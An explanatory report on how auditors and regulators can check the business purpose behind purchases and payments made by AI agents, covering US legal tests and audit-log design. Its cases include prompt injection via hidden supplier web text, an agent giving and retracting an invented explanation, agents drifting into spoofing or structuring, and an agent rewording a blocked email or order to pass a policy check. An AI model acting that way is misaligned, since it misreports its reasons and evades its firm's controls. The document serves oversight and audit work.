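# Checking the Stated Business Purpose of Payments and Purchases Made by AI Agents

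## What a stated purpose is, and why an agent's is hard to check

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps, such as placing an order, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies have begun to let agents buy goods, pay invoices and trade. When an employee spends company money, someone normally records the reason on a requisition, on an expense form or in an email to the finance department. An agent can do the same. An action's stated purpose is the commercial reason given for it. The reason may come from the agent or from the deploying firm (the organisation that puts the agent to work and for which it acts), and may be given before the action or long after it.

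Auditors, tax authorities and regulators rely on stated purposes because a bank entry rarely shows what a payment was for. A $40,000 transfer to a consultancy looks the same whether the consultancy did the work or did nothing and belongs to the buyer's brother-in-law. An agent's purpose is harder still to check because an outsider usually cannot observe the process that produced the purchase. That process is a very large calculation inside a model, and people see only the resulting action and some text about it.

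### From instruction to payment

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in its post *Trustworthy agents in practice* that an agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, while other software follows a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. In Anthropic's example, an agent is handling receipts from a business trip. If the expense system flags a hotel bill above the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again.

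A purchase runs through the same loop. Somebody types a request, and the deploying firm's standing instructions travel with it, for example a spending limit or a list of approved suppliers. The model receives all of this as text and writes a next step, also as text. On its own it can do no more than that. What turns the text into an order is the harness, which on the definition in United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) is the software through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. (Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates.)

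Tools connect an agent to other systems. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes tools that fetch information, such as a database query, from tools that change something, such as an update to a customer record. One sample agent in the guide, a sales assistant, has a tool named "initiate_purchase_order". To compare suppliers, an agent calls a search tool and reads the results. Once it chooses one, it writes a call to the ordering tool with the supplier's name, the item and the amount, and the harness passes the call on, perhaps after checking it against a limit or asking a person. The agent pays through another call, to a bank or a card network.

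The firm may hold a mandate, a signed record of what it authorised the agent to buy or pay and within what limits. The bank and the supplier hold their own records, which the agent does not control.

When an agent states the purpose of an order, that statement is more text from the same model that placed the order. The agent may write it in a justification field on the order, in its reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an action, which the firm may or may not keep), or weeks later when someone in accounts asks. A model reads its own trace as it works, so a purpose written there can influence the order that follows, but an answer given weeks later cannot have influenced the order. The supplier ships based on the item, amount and address, so unless somebody checks the justification field, an order with a wrong reason in it goes through as easily as one with the right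 reason.

Ordinary purchasing software does not raise this problem, or not in the same form. If a program reorders bolts whenever stock falls below 500, that rule is the reason for the purchase, and anyone with access to the program can read it. OpenAI draws a related contrast in payment fraud detection between a traditional rules engine, which works like a checklist, and an agent, which weighs context and can flag a payment that breaks no clear rule. Firms want agents for untidy work because of this flexibility, but it also means that no single line in the program contains the reason for a given purchase.

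### Agents that already buy and pay

On 2 March 2026, Santander (2026) and Mastercard announced what they described as Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. The agent bought a T-shirt, according to The Independent's *Santander and Mastercard complete live payment executed by AI agent* (2026). The bank ran the test in a controlled environment but sent the payment through its live infrastructure, and the agent worked within preset limits and permissions. Santander said the pilot was not a commercial rollout.

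A purchase announced in July comes closer to what a procurement department does. Visa and Lianlian (2026), the card network and a Hong Kong-listed payments company, reported that Lianlian's agent had obtained a product sample for a business in a single workflow. The agent identified the purchasing requirement, recommended suppliers, compared the options, placed the order and paid, all within preset spending controls and approval parameters. Taken literally, this means the agent itself determined what the business needed, though it may have only interpreted a person's request. The companies promise businesses "visibility into commercial decision-making" but do not describe how the agent chose the supplier.

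Volumes are already larger elsewhere. Coupa (2026), which sells spending-management software, reported that one of its agents had run 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, in 14 batches over five weeks. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports that a person or a separate system still has to approve the release of the money. If one approval covers one batch, it covers about 170 payments on average, and a reviewer seems unlikely to weigh the reason for each of them.

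All of these are companies' accounts of their own products. They are decent evidence that agents can carry a purchase through to payment, but they contain almost no information on how often an agent buys the wrong thing or misstates its reason for buying.

### Three questions inside "business purpose"

Someone who asks whether a purchase had a business purpose may want to know whether the firm really had a need for the spending, such as a shortage, a project or a customer order. They may be asking about fit, meaning whether buying this product from this supplier at this price serves that need. Or they may want to know the operative reason, meaning what actually led the agent to act, whether or not anyone stated it.

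In everyday speech one answer serves for all of these questions, usually without harm, but the answers can differ. Suppose a firm is short of printers and its agent buys suitable ones at a fair price. The need is real and the printers fit it, but the agent may have picked that seller because the seller's web page carried a hidden line telling agents to buy there. Anthropic calls such a line a prompt injection, a malicious instruction inside material that the agent has to process, and warns that its own layers of defence do not guarantee protection against it. Now suppose instead that the agent misreads a stock file and orders printers to cover a shortage that does not exist. Its explanation would be sincere, if that word applies to software, but wrong about the need. In a third case, the shortage is real and the agent acts on it, but the printers do not work with the firm's computers.

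Each question requires different evidence. Forecasts, stock counts and customer orders help show whether the firm needed the purchase, and quotes, contracts and delivery notes help show whether the purchase fit the need. Neither set of records reveals the agent's operative reason, because an agent that reasoned well and an agent that a seller manipulated could both buy something the firm needed at a sensible price. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which an explanation or a reasoning trace names the factors that produced the action, so an explanation can describe the firm accurately and still be unfaithful if it omits what led the agent to buy.

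If the printers arrived and work, some checkers don't need to know why the agent bought them. An accountant deciding whether the printers are a genuine cost can stop after checking need and fit. The operative reason matters more to someone deciding whether to let the agent keep buying, since an agent that follows a seller's hidden text this month may well follow it next month, when the goods are useless. How much a regulator has to check depends on the rule in question.

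Speaking of *the* operative reason is also something of a simplification. A model's output depends on everything in its context, and several factors may each have been necessary. People also seldom buy anything for exactly one reason.

### Human reasons were never observable either

Auditors have long worked without access to motives. *AS 2401*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) fraud standard for auditors of US listed companies, makes intent the main difference between fraud and error. Yet the board acknowledges in footnote 4 that "an audit is not designed to determine intent". According to the same footnote, the auditor must obtain reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty, that the financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether intentional or not.

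In an appendix to the standard, the board lists three conditions generally present in fraud: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and an ability to rationalise the act. The board says signs of rationalisation "may not be susceptible to observation" when managers falsify reports, and generally are not when employees steal. An auditor who learns of such signs should still take them into account. The parallel with purchasing is loose, because the board is describing attitudes that let a person justify a fraud, and most odd purchases are not frauds. Still, if an audit cannot be relied on to detect how a thief justifies stealing, it is unlikely to detect why an honest buyer preferred one supplier to another.

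The board also does not treat what people tell auditors as proof. It warns that people committing fraud may misrepresent information when asked, forge signatures or falsify electronic approvals, and that several people in a firm may give the auditor the same misleading explanation. Suspicious signs may also have innocent explanations, such as a missing contract that was only misfiled. Auditors therefore compare explanations with documents, and the standard requires them to examine the business purpose of significant unusual transactions in this way.

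So it would be wrong to hold agents to a test that human buyers never passed, but some things do change when the buyer is an agent.

One reason an agent's stated purpose is hard to check is that a language model can write a fluent reason for any purchase within seconds, even when it has no record of one. A dishonest employee has to invent a story, remember it and risk a colleague contradicting it. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes a shopping agent that put 72 eggs in an investor's order. When the investor asked why, the agent replied that it could find no note explaining the quantity, but then said it had misread the line for eggs in a photograph of his shopping list. He pointed out that the list had no line for eggs. The agent withdrew the explanation and wrote that it had added them without any reason, an answer with no better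 support than the one before it. The misread list was a plausible explanation, and the investor could disprove it only because he still had the list. The evidence here is one user's screenshot, which is much weaker than the experiments in which researchers plant a factor and see whether a model's explanation mentions it.

An agent also can't be questioned the way an employee can. The PCAOB includes staff interviews among the responses to a fraud risk, and a court can question a purchasing manager under oath, with a penalty for lying. An agent has no liberty or career to lose, and questioning it afterwards produces new text, possibly from a model that no longer has access to the original material. The people around the agent can still testify about the instructions they wrote and the limits they approved.

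An investigator also has to look for an agent's motive in different places than a person's. The PCAOB lists personal debts and resentment over pay or expected layoffs among the pressures that can lead to theft. An agent has no debts, and whatever pushed it towards a supplier came from its training, its instructions or something it read during the task, such as the supplier's own web page.

In one respect, an agent is easier to investigate than a human buyer, because its decision can sometimes be rerun. An investigator can repeat the decision in a test setting, with the same inputs or with one of them changed, and see whether the order changes. A human buyer cannot make the decision again with no memory of the first time. A rerun is possible only if the firm kept the inputs and the same version of the model is still available. Even identical inputs can produce different outputs, so a rerun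 gives evidence of what the agent tends to do in that situation but cannot replay the original decision with certainty. If the necessary records are gone, the remaining evidence may neither support nor contradict a claim about the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) calls such a claim undecidable.

### A constructed case: the $180,000 order

In this invented example, a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy services. The agent orders $180,000 of cloud computing (processing power and storage rented over the internet) from a supplier that is new to the manufacturer. Two other suppliers quoted $150,000 and $165,000 for the work, so the order costs 20% more than the lower quote and about 9% more than the other.

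The agent's stated reason is that the firm needs the capacity for fourth-quarter demand and that only this supplier can deliver by 1 October.

The claim about demand concerns the firm's need. The claim about delivery concerns fit, and it is the only part of the agent's statement that accounts for the higher price. The agent did not write that it made its choice because of the delivery date, though most people who read the two claims together would assume so.

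## Finding out which purpose the law asks about

US law has no single test of business purpose, so whether it matters why the agent chose the $180,000 supplier depends on who is checking and under which rule. An investigator could spend a month reconstructing the reason an agent acted on and then find that it did not affect the outcome of the case.

Before gathering evidence, a checker should establish whose purpose counts and what kind of test applies. An objective test depends on external facts, such as whether goods arrived or a company's finances changed. A state-of-mind test depends on what someone knew, intended or was trying to achieve, which investigators have to infer from conduct, documents and testimony. Some rules combine the two.

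AI agents make it harder to say whose purpose counts. In law, an agent is a person or company with power to act for another, and courts often attribute what a human agent knows or intends to the firm they act for. An AI agent is not a legal person, and US courts have not settled how far to treat the reason it acted on as the firm's own. Its reasoning can still be evidence about the people who instructed it, approved its work or left it running.

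### Tax benefits without economic substance

US tax authorities can refuse a deduction or other tax benefit when the deal behind it has no economic substance. The doctrine goes back to the case of Evelyn Gregory. In 1928 she wanted to sell shares that her company held. She would have owed more tax if she had taken them as a dividend, so she created a new company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it within days and sold the shares herself. On paper, these steps met the tax statute's definition of a corporate reorganisation.

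The appeals court ruled against Gregory because she had not done what the statute intended. The law firm Klehr's *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) quotes the judges as saying that if she had, it would not have mattered that it was all "an elaborate scheme to get rid of income taxes". The Supreme Court agreed in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). It put her tax motive aside, looked at what had happened and found an operation with no business purpose. In that ruling, "purpose" describes the transaction more than Gregory's state of mind. Later courts gave motive more weight. Klehr also cites a 2001 appeals decision under which a court must disregard even a deal with real economic effects if it has no business purpose and was motivated by tax avoidance.

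Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010, as section 7701(o). *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, by Preng, Webber and Vasquez, calls the test "conjunctive", meaning that a deal must pass both parts. The deal must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for entering into it. Federal income tax savings do not count towards either part. Expected profit counts only if the present value of the pre-tax profit is substantial compared with the present value of the tax benefit. An expected profit of $10,000 would do little to help a deal that should save $1 million in tax.

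In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the Tenth Circuit applied the test to Project Soy, a deliberate four-step plan that the telecommunications company Liberty Global carried out over four days in December 2018. The first three steps generated $4.8 billion of earnings on paper, which the company used to support a $2.4 billion deduction when it sold a Belgian subsidiary to its UK parent. It then sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. The company admitted that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial non-tax purpose, so nobody had to infer its purpose. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant to such transactions, and it lost.

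The judges disagreed about when a court should apply the test. Section 7701(o) covers transactions to which the doctrine "is relevant". The majority found it relevant where a taxpayer uses the letter of the code to get a benefit that Congress did not intend, and called the dispute over a separate relevance test "a red herring". Judge Eid, dissenting, argued that this makes the word "relevant" redundant and lets the government attack whatever transactions it dislikes. The law firm Proskauer had already noted that the Tax Court and the district court in Liberty Global's case disagreed on this point. A checker outside the Tenth Circuit may therefore have to decide whether the doctrine is relevant before examining a transaction's purpose.

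Suppose a corporate group tells an AI agent to maximise its cash after tax, and the agent moves assets between subsidiaries. If the move leaves the group's economic position unchanged, the tax benefit fails the test whatever the agent's reason was. If the position did change, the purpose of the taxpayer, which is the company, also matters. A log showing that the agent considered only tax would be unfavourable evidence for the company, but directors who had approved the move for a commercial reason could still give that reason.

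The company may be worse off if no director or manager considered the move. Taxpayers normally have to prove that they are entitled to a deduction, and a company that left everything to the agent may have no human purpose to prove. It would then have to persuade a court that its general instructions or the agent's reasoning supplied the purpose.

### Transactions a bank must report

Banks work under a looser standard because they must report suspicions, not establish guilt. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report for a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that someone designed the transaction to evade reporting rules. The duty also covers a transaction that has "no business or apparent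 lawful purpose", or that is unusual for the customer, if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

That test depends only on the bank's state of mind, so nobody has to prove what the customer wanted. The phrase "has reason to suspect" is objective enough to cover a bank that should have been suspicious but was not. The bank has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts, or up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

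An agent's actual reason for a payment affects the result only if the bank learns of it or sees signs of it. A reasonable but wrong explanation may be enough to prevent a report. Suppose an agent pays a consultancy because of hidden text on the consultancy's website, then tells the bank that the money is for a market study. If the firm does commission market studies and the amount is normal, the bank may have no reason to doubt the answer. The rule requires the bank to examine the facts, so it should not accept a fluent explanation alone, but its staff have no practical way to find out why the agent made the payment.

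An auditor also cannot treat a bank's silence as evidence that the payment was proper. Banks must keep suspicious activity reports confidential, even from the customer. They also need not document a decision not to file, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), from FinCEN (the Treasury's financial crimes bureau) and four banking regulators. If an auditor finds no report, the bank may have accepted the explanation, never asked for one, or filed a report that it cannot disclose.

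### Splitting cash to avoid a report

A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The threshold was still in force in September 2026, though the Treasury Secretary told Congress that month that the department was working on increases, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. Splitting up a sum to keep the bank from filing the report is a crime called structuring.

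The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to a person who acts "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. It also covers attempts and helping someone else. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another US law or if the offence was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. A parallel ban covers cash paid to ordinary businesses, which have their own reporting duties. FinCEN's definition covers any amount of cash, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, in any manner, so the crime differs from an ordinary series of deposits in its purpose.

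The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994) helps show what "purpose" means here. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from blackjack and arrived with $100,000 in cash. Staff told him they would have to report a cash payment over $10,000 but not a cashier's cheque. When he learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought cheques, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank.

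Ratzlaf admitted that he wanted to avoid the reports. The Court still reversed his conviction, five to four, because the statute then punished only "willful" violations. The majority took this to mean that he had to know structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year. Prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the report, according to *Structuring*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice guide for prosecutors.

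The difference between purpose and motive matters when reading an agent's log. In *Ratzlaf*, Justice Ginsburg described a shopkeeper who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she fears a tax audit, and a man who makes small deposits because he thinks the bank's reports might attract burglars. Neither motive is especially wicked, but both people split their cash so that the bank will not file a report, and since the 1994 amendment that purpose has been enough to make the deposits illegal structuring. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week because that is how much her till holds is not structuring.

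The eCFR's *Structured transactions*, the regulation that repeats the ban, also applies to a "person". If an agent avoids the threshold because it has learned that reports are a nuisance, its operative reason is much like the first shopkeeper's purpose. Prosecutors would still need a person who shared that reason, or a court willing to attribute it to the firm.

### Orders placed in order to cancel them

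Spoofing is a way to mislead other traders in a financial market. For example, a trader who wants to buy at a lower price places a large sell order. Other traders see the order and expect the price to fall. Once it does, the first trader buys and cancels the sell order. Congress banned spoofing in 2010 in section 4c(a)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and other derivatives. The section defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

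Cancelling an order proves little by itself, because honest trading firms cancel most of their orders as prices move. To violate the ban, a trader must already intend to cancel the order when placing it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the ban in civil cases, said in its 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove a knowing violation beyond reasonable doubt.

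Of the five rules, the ban on spoofing is probably the one for which the operative reason matters most. Suppose an agent offers 500 contracts for sale and withdraws the offer two seconds later. It may have placed the order to make a sale and then revised its forecast, or it may have placed it only to push the price down. The exchange would receive the same two messages in either case. With conventional trading software, investigators can look at what the programmer wrote and what the trader asked for, as prosecutors did in the case against Michael Coscia. But an agent that has learned from past results that placing and withdrawing large orders is profitable may behave like a spoofer even though nobody asked it to.

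The agent's operative reason would then point towards spoofing, even though every human involved could truthfully deny intending to spoof. Some proposals would therefore replace intent with objective standards. As the law is now worded, investigators have to find the intent in a person, such as a trader who saw the pattern, understood it and kept the agent running because it made money.

### Accurate books and working controls

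Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1977, applies to issuers, here mainly companies whose shares trade on US markets. An issuer must keep books, records and accounts that reflect its transactions accurately, fairly and in reasonable detail. It must also maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance, among other things, that transactions follow management's authorisation. In both requirements, "reasonable" means what would satisfy prudent officials running their own affairs.

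Section 13(b)(2) does not require intent. Congress left out the word "knowingly", which it used in section 13(b)(5) to cover people who deliberately falsify records or get round the controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can therefore bring a civil case against a company by showing only that its records were wrong or its controls inadequate.

If the manufacturer in the $180,000 case is an issuer, its ledger should show that it bought cloud computing from this supplier at that price. The entry is accurate if that happened, even if hidden text on the supplier's website influenced the agent. The justification field could still be false. If it states that only this supplier could deliver by 1 October, but another supplier had offered the same date in writing, the company holds a false record even though no human lied. Whether the SEC could treat that record as a violation is debatable.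 The Act defines "records" broadly enough to include text in "ordinary or machine language", but the duty concerns the company's transactions and assets, and a mistaken comparison between suppliers may not be closely enough related to either.

The agent's operative reason can also reveal a weakness in the controls. If a company lets its agent spend $180,000 and cannot detect when a seller's web page steers the choice, it may struggle to show that its purchases follow management's authorisation. The SEC would still be judging the control, and could find the same fault even if the agent had happened to choose well.

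### The rules side by side

| Rule | Kind of test, and whose purpose counts | Who must show what | Could the agent's operative reason change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic substance, 26 U.S.C. 7701(o) | Objective as to economic position; the taxpayer's purpose as well | The taxpayer normally has to show a meaningful change in position and a substantial non-tax purpose | No, if the economic position did not change. Otherwise possibly, as evidence of the taxpayer's purpose |
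| Suspicious activity reports, 31 CFR 1020.320 | Largely objective; the bank's own knowledge or suspicion | The bank must report if it has reason to suspect; nobody has to prove the customer's purpose | Only if the bank learns of it or sees signs of it |
| Structuring, 31 U.S.C. 5324 | State of mind of a person | Prosecutors must prove a purpose of evading the report | As evidence about a person. By itself, only if a court attributes it to the firm |
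| Spoofing, Commodity Exchange Act section 4c(a)(5)(C) | State of mind when the order goes in | The CFTC or prosecutors must prove intent to cancel before execution | As evidence about a person, and often important evidence. By itself, only through attribution |
| Books and controls, Exchange Act section 13(b)(2) | Objective; nobody's purpose | The SEC must show inaccurate records or inadequate controls | Generally no, though it may expose a false record or a weak control |

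Most of the table does not apply to the $180,000 order. A manufacturer that pays by bank transfer handles no cash, so it cannot be structuring cash transactions, and it is not trading derivatives. A tax authority also seems unlikely to invoke economic substance against a company that bought computing power and used it. The bank's reporting duty still applies, as does the company's duty to keep accurate books if it is an issuer. For both duties, a checker can do most of the checking with evidence about need and fit, much as auditors do under AS 2401.

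### Three deposits of $8,000

Splitting a payment causes trouble when the payment is in cash, and an agent can arrange the split without handling the money. Suppose an employee tells an agent to get $24,000 of cash takings into the firm's bank account and to avoid delays, but doesn't mention reports or thresholds. The agent books three couriers, who each deposit $8,000.

If all three deposits reach the same bank on the same day, the bank must still report them. Under the eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. The bank will almost certainly know whose money it is, since it is all going into one account. All the bank's US branches count as one institution. Weekend deposits count as received on the next business day, so cash paid in on Saturday, Sunday and Monday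 could add up to $24,000 for Monday.

A company may also know things that the staff at its outlets don't. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* deals with a customer who gave $7,000 in cash to each of two outlets of a money transmitter on one day. Neither outlet knew about the other's transaction, but the licensed company knew about both, and FinCEN began its answer with what the institution knows.

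Now suppose the couriers go on three different business days, or to three different banks. No bank receives more than $10,000 in a day, so none has to file a currency transaction report. The deposits look exactly like structuring, since someone has split a sum above the threshold into sums below it.

A finding of structuring would still require a person who acted for the purpose of evading the report. The employee wanted speed and did not know that the agent would split the money. Each courier knew about only one bag of $8,000, and a courier who helps without aiming to evade a report does not commit the offence. The firm could act only through its people and its software, and none of its people considered so far had the required purpose.

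An investigator would still want to know why the agent chose $8,000. The courier company's insurance might cover no more than $10,000 a trip, in which case the reporting threshold had nothing to do with the choice. Or the agent may have learned from its training data or a banking website that deposits over $10,000 involve a time-consuming form, and avoided the report to save time. A human who reasoned this way would probably be in trouble, because saving time was only the motive, and the person pursued it by keeping the bank from filing. When an agent reasons this way, the case against the firm depends on attributing the agent's purpose to the firm, and prosecutors could not safely assume that a court would accept that.

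The position changes if the employee reads in the log that the agent kept each deposit under $10,000 to avoid a report, and then tells it to do the same next week. The employee now knows about the report and has chosen to continue. Prosecutors would have to prove that the employee's purpose was to evade the report and that the employee had not simply skimmed the log, but the log entry and the instruction would give them some evidence.

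The bank can decide whether to file a suspicious activity report without resolving any of this. FinCEN and the other regulators state in their guidance that deposits near the threshold are not enough to require one. But $24,000 is well above the $5,000 minimum, and the bank may notice that a customer who used to send one courier a week now sends three on consecutive days. It must file a suspicious activity report if that gives it reason to suspect that someone designed the deposits to evade a report, or if the pattern is unusual for this customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

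A copy of the courier's insurance terms, dated before the deposits, might well satisfy the bank, but a paragraph from the agent about efficient logistics should count for much less. The bank rule also covers a transaction "designed to evade" reporting requirements and, unlike the criminal ban, does not tie that design to a person. If the bank somehow saw the log entry about staying under $10,000, it would have good grounds to report the deposits even if no human at the firm had thought about the threshold.

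## Recording the purpose and the action so that both can be checked

The courier's insurance terms would help the firm with its bank because they were written by an insurer and before anyone asked about the deposits. A firm can plan for its agent's purchases to leave similar evidence, but it has to decide in advance what it will claim about a purchase and which records could prove that claim wrong. "We bought this for the business" is too vague because it names no rule the purchase had to meet, and almost any invoice is consistent with it.

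### What makes a claim checkable

The method in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* comes from assurance work, in which an accountant checks a client's statement about something other than its accounts, such as its carbon emissions. Before taking the job, the accountant must establish that suitable criteria exist and the evidence is obtainable. By analogy, a claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict from those records. The firm and the auditor must agree on all of this before they look at the records. Otherwise the firm could choose whichever version of the claim fits the evidence.

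In the paper's example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is narrower. It covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a named policy, and it accepts one approval for a batch of documents.

The verdict is *contradicted* if the records establish that even one action within the scope broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the log that should contain it must be complete for the period. The verdict is *supported* only if there is evidence that the records captured every action within the scope, and each action met the policy. In all other cases the verdict is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled the matter.

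Only records from the period in question can support a claim about what an agent did, because its settings show only what it should have done. For example, if a firm configures its agent to ask for approval above $50,000, the configuration file doesn't show whether the agent asked.

The paper's cases are invented for teaching, and it reports no test of how often auditors using the method reach the right verdict.

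### Rewriting the $180,000 order

The agent stated that it ordered the cloud computing capacity because the manufacturer needed it for fourth-quarter demand and only this supplier could deliver by 1 October. Suppose the agent placed the order on 10 September, and version 2 of the manufacturer's purchasing policy covers orders above $50,000. Under that policy, the agent may reject a cheaper quote only if an approved forecast shows the need and each cheaper supplier has given a later delivery date by email. The agent must also record its reason before it orders.

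| | Need | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On 10 September, the approved forecast for the fourth quarter exceeded the capacity the firm already had | The chosen supplier had offered delivery by 1 October, and both cheaper suppliers had given later dates |
| Scope | This order | This order and the three quotes |
| Records and writers | Forecast, from the planning team; existing capacity, from the current cloud provider's contract | Quotes and emails, written by the three suppliers and stored by the firm's mail server |
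| Supported if | The forecast in force that day shows a shortfall | All three suppliers' emails survive and contain those dates |
| Contradicted if | That forecast shows no shortfall | A cheaper supplier had offered 1 October or sooner, the chosen one had not, or a complete mail archive contains no date from one of them |
| Undecidable if | The planning system has overwritten that version | A date is missing and the archive is incomplete |

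The agent's claim, "Only this supplier", is broader than the delivery claim because it covers every cloud provider in the market. Three quotes cannot establish that. Neither claim covers the reason the agent acted on.

An auditor can check a claim about a single known order without a complete log. More often, though, the auditor will want to check every order above $50,000 in a quarter, and then an order missing from the log could change the conclusion.

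### How one missing field can block a check

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an auditor can decide whether an agent complied with a policy only if the auditor can recover every field the policy requires from the relevant log entries, taken together. If a required field is missing from all of those entries, the policy is undecidable for that log.

More logging does not help if the new entries still lack the field needed to check the policy. The manufacturer's policy depends on the delivery dates in the cheaper quotes. If its log contains the supplier, price and time of ten thousand orders but no delivery dates, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether any order placed despite a cheaper quote complied. The auditor would have to find the dates elsewhere, for example in the mail archive.

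The proof covers only rules that a machine could check, such as a rule that every cheaper supplier must have offered a later date. Checking whether a price is "reasonable" requires judgement, even if the log is perfect.

Nian and colleagues therefore measure two properties of a log separately. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the log keeps for those actions. A log that notes every payment but leaves out the payee and the amount has full coverage but poor fidelity. Standards can also leave out necessary fields. In September 2026, a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a draft on agent identity that sets seven minimum audit fields. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, those fields include the action requested but not its arguments,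 such as the recipient.

A recorded field can also be lost later. In one of the paper's cases, a firm loses an hour of its approval log while moving to new storage, and an email from that hour has no approval in any surviving record. The auditor should mark the email as undecidable rather than as a violation, because a person may well have approved it, and should report the lost log separately as a failure of record-keeping.

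### A reason written before the order

Suppose the agent enters its reason in the purchasing system at 09:12 on 10 September, three minutes before ordering. It cites version 7 of the demand forecast and budget line 4410, and adds that the cheaper suppliers would deliver too late. Now suppose instead that it leaves the field blank and an auditor asks for the reason in February. The agent searches the firm's files, finds the same forecast and budget line, and writes the same sentence.

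If the auditor wants to know whether the purchase was needed, a reason given in February is almost as useful as one recorded in September, because the auditor will check the forecast either way. The timing matters more if the auditor wants to know whether the firm had that reason when it ordered. In September, the agent could use only documents that existed then, and the firm was committing itself to a reason that might later look foolish. By February, the agent has five more months of documents to choose from. If version 8 of the forecast, from November, shows a shortage and version 7 does not, the agent may cite version 8, even though it cannot have prompted an order in September. An auditor should therefore check that every document the agent cites existed on the day of the order. Because the manufacturer's policy requires a reason before the order, a blank field in a complete log is a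 violation, however good the February answer is.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, requires each entry to record whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. An entry written afterwards can document the result, but it cannot prove that a check took place before the action.

The label is only as reliable as the software that writes it, and an agent may control its own clock. Sharif's draft therefore allows an outside time-stamping authority to certify when an entry existed. The firm sends the authority a fingerprint of the entry, and the authority returns it with a signed date. The firm has to do this when it makes the entry because, as Nian and colleagues point out, signing a log later protects it only from then on and cannot show whether anyone had already changed it.

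The budget line can provide a second date. If the finance system reserved $180,000 against line 4410 before the order, someone other than the agent wrote that record. The reservation would also help a reviewer spot an odd purpose, for instance if line 4410 were the factory maintenance budget.

### What a purchase log should contain

Sharif's draft requires twelve fields in each entry. They identify the entry, the session, the agent and its software version. They also give the time, the type of action, its details and its outcome. Others show how well the agent's identity has been verified and when the software wrote the entry. The remaining fields link the entry to the previous one in two ways.

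The draft includes an example log of a £500 payment, with six entries. The session opens, the agent requests a sanctions check, the check comes back clear, the agent decides to approve, the payment goes out, and the session closes after 1.21 seconds. The decision entry cites version 3.2 of a payment policy, names the model and records that the agent considered two alternatives. An auditor could learn from these entries that the agent paid £500 under that policy, but not whom it paid or what the money was for.

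To protect personal data, Sharif bars raw inputs and outputs from the log and replaces them with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a text. A firm may store the originals in a separate system. If an auditor later receives a quote or a reasoning trace, the auditor can use the hash to check whether it is the text the agent used. But nobody can recover the text from the hash, so the hash is of little use if the firm has deleted the original.

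A firm that wants to check purposes therefore has to record more than the draft requires. Every entry should include the order number. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. Internal auditors found that the agents' tool calls had been logged but that nobody could trace the logs to individual cases.

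The log should identify the policy version the agent read, which may differ from the one in force. In the same deployment, an outdated policy had stayed in the agents' document store, and they kept asking for extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. The log should also include the model version and the firm's standing instructions, since nobody can later rerun the decision without them.

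The record needs a full entry for each option the agent rejected. In Sharif's draft, the field for alternatives is optional and holds only a number. For the cloud order, that number might be 2, from which an auditor could learn nothing about the $150,000 quote. A useful entry would give the supplier's name, price and delivery date, a hash of the quote and the agent's reason for rejecting it.

Failed attempts belong in the log too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, changes the text and gets it approved on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether it was approved the first time or reworded to get round the policy. The same would be true if an agent tried to order $210,000 of computing, was blocked by a $200,000 limit and then submitted an order for $180,000.

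### Hash chaining, step by step

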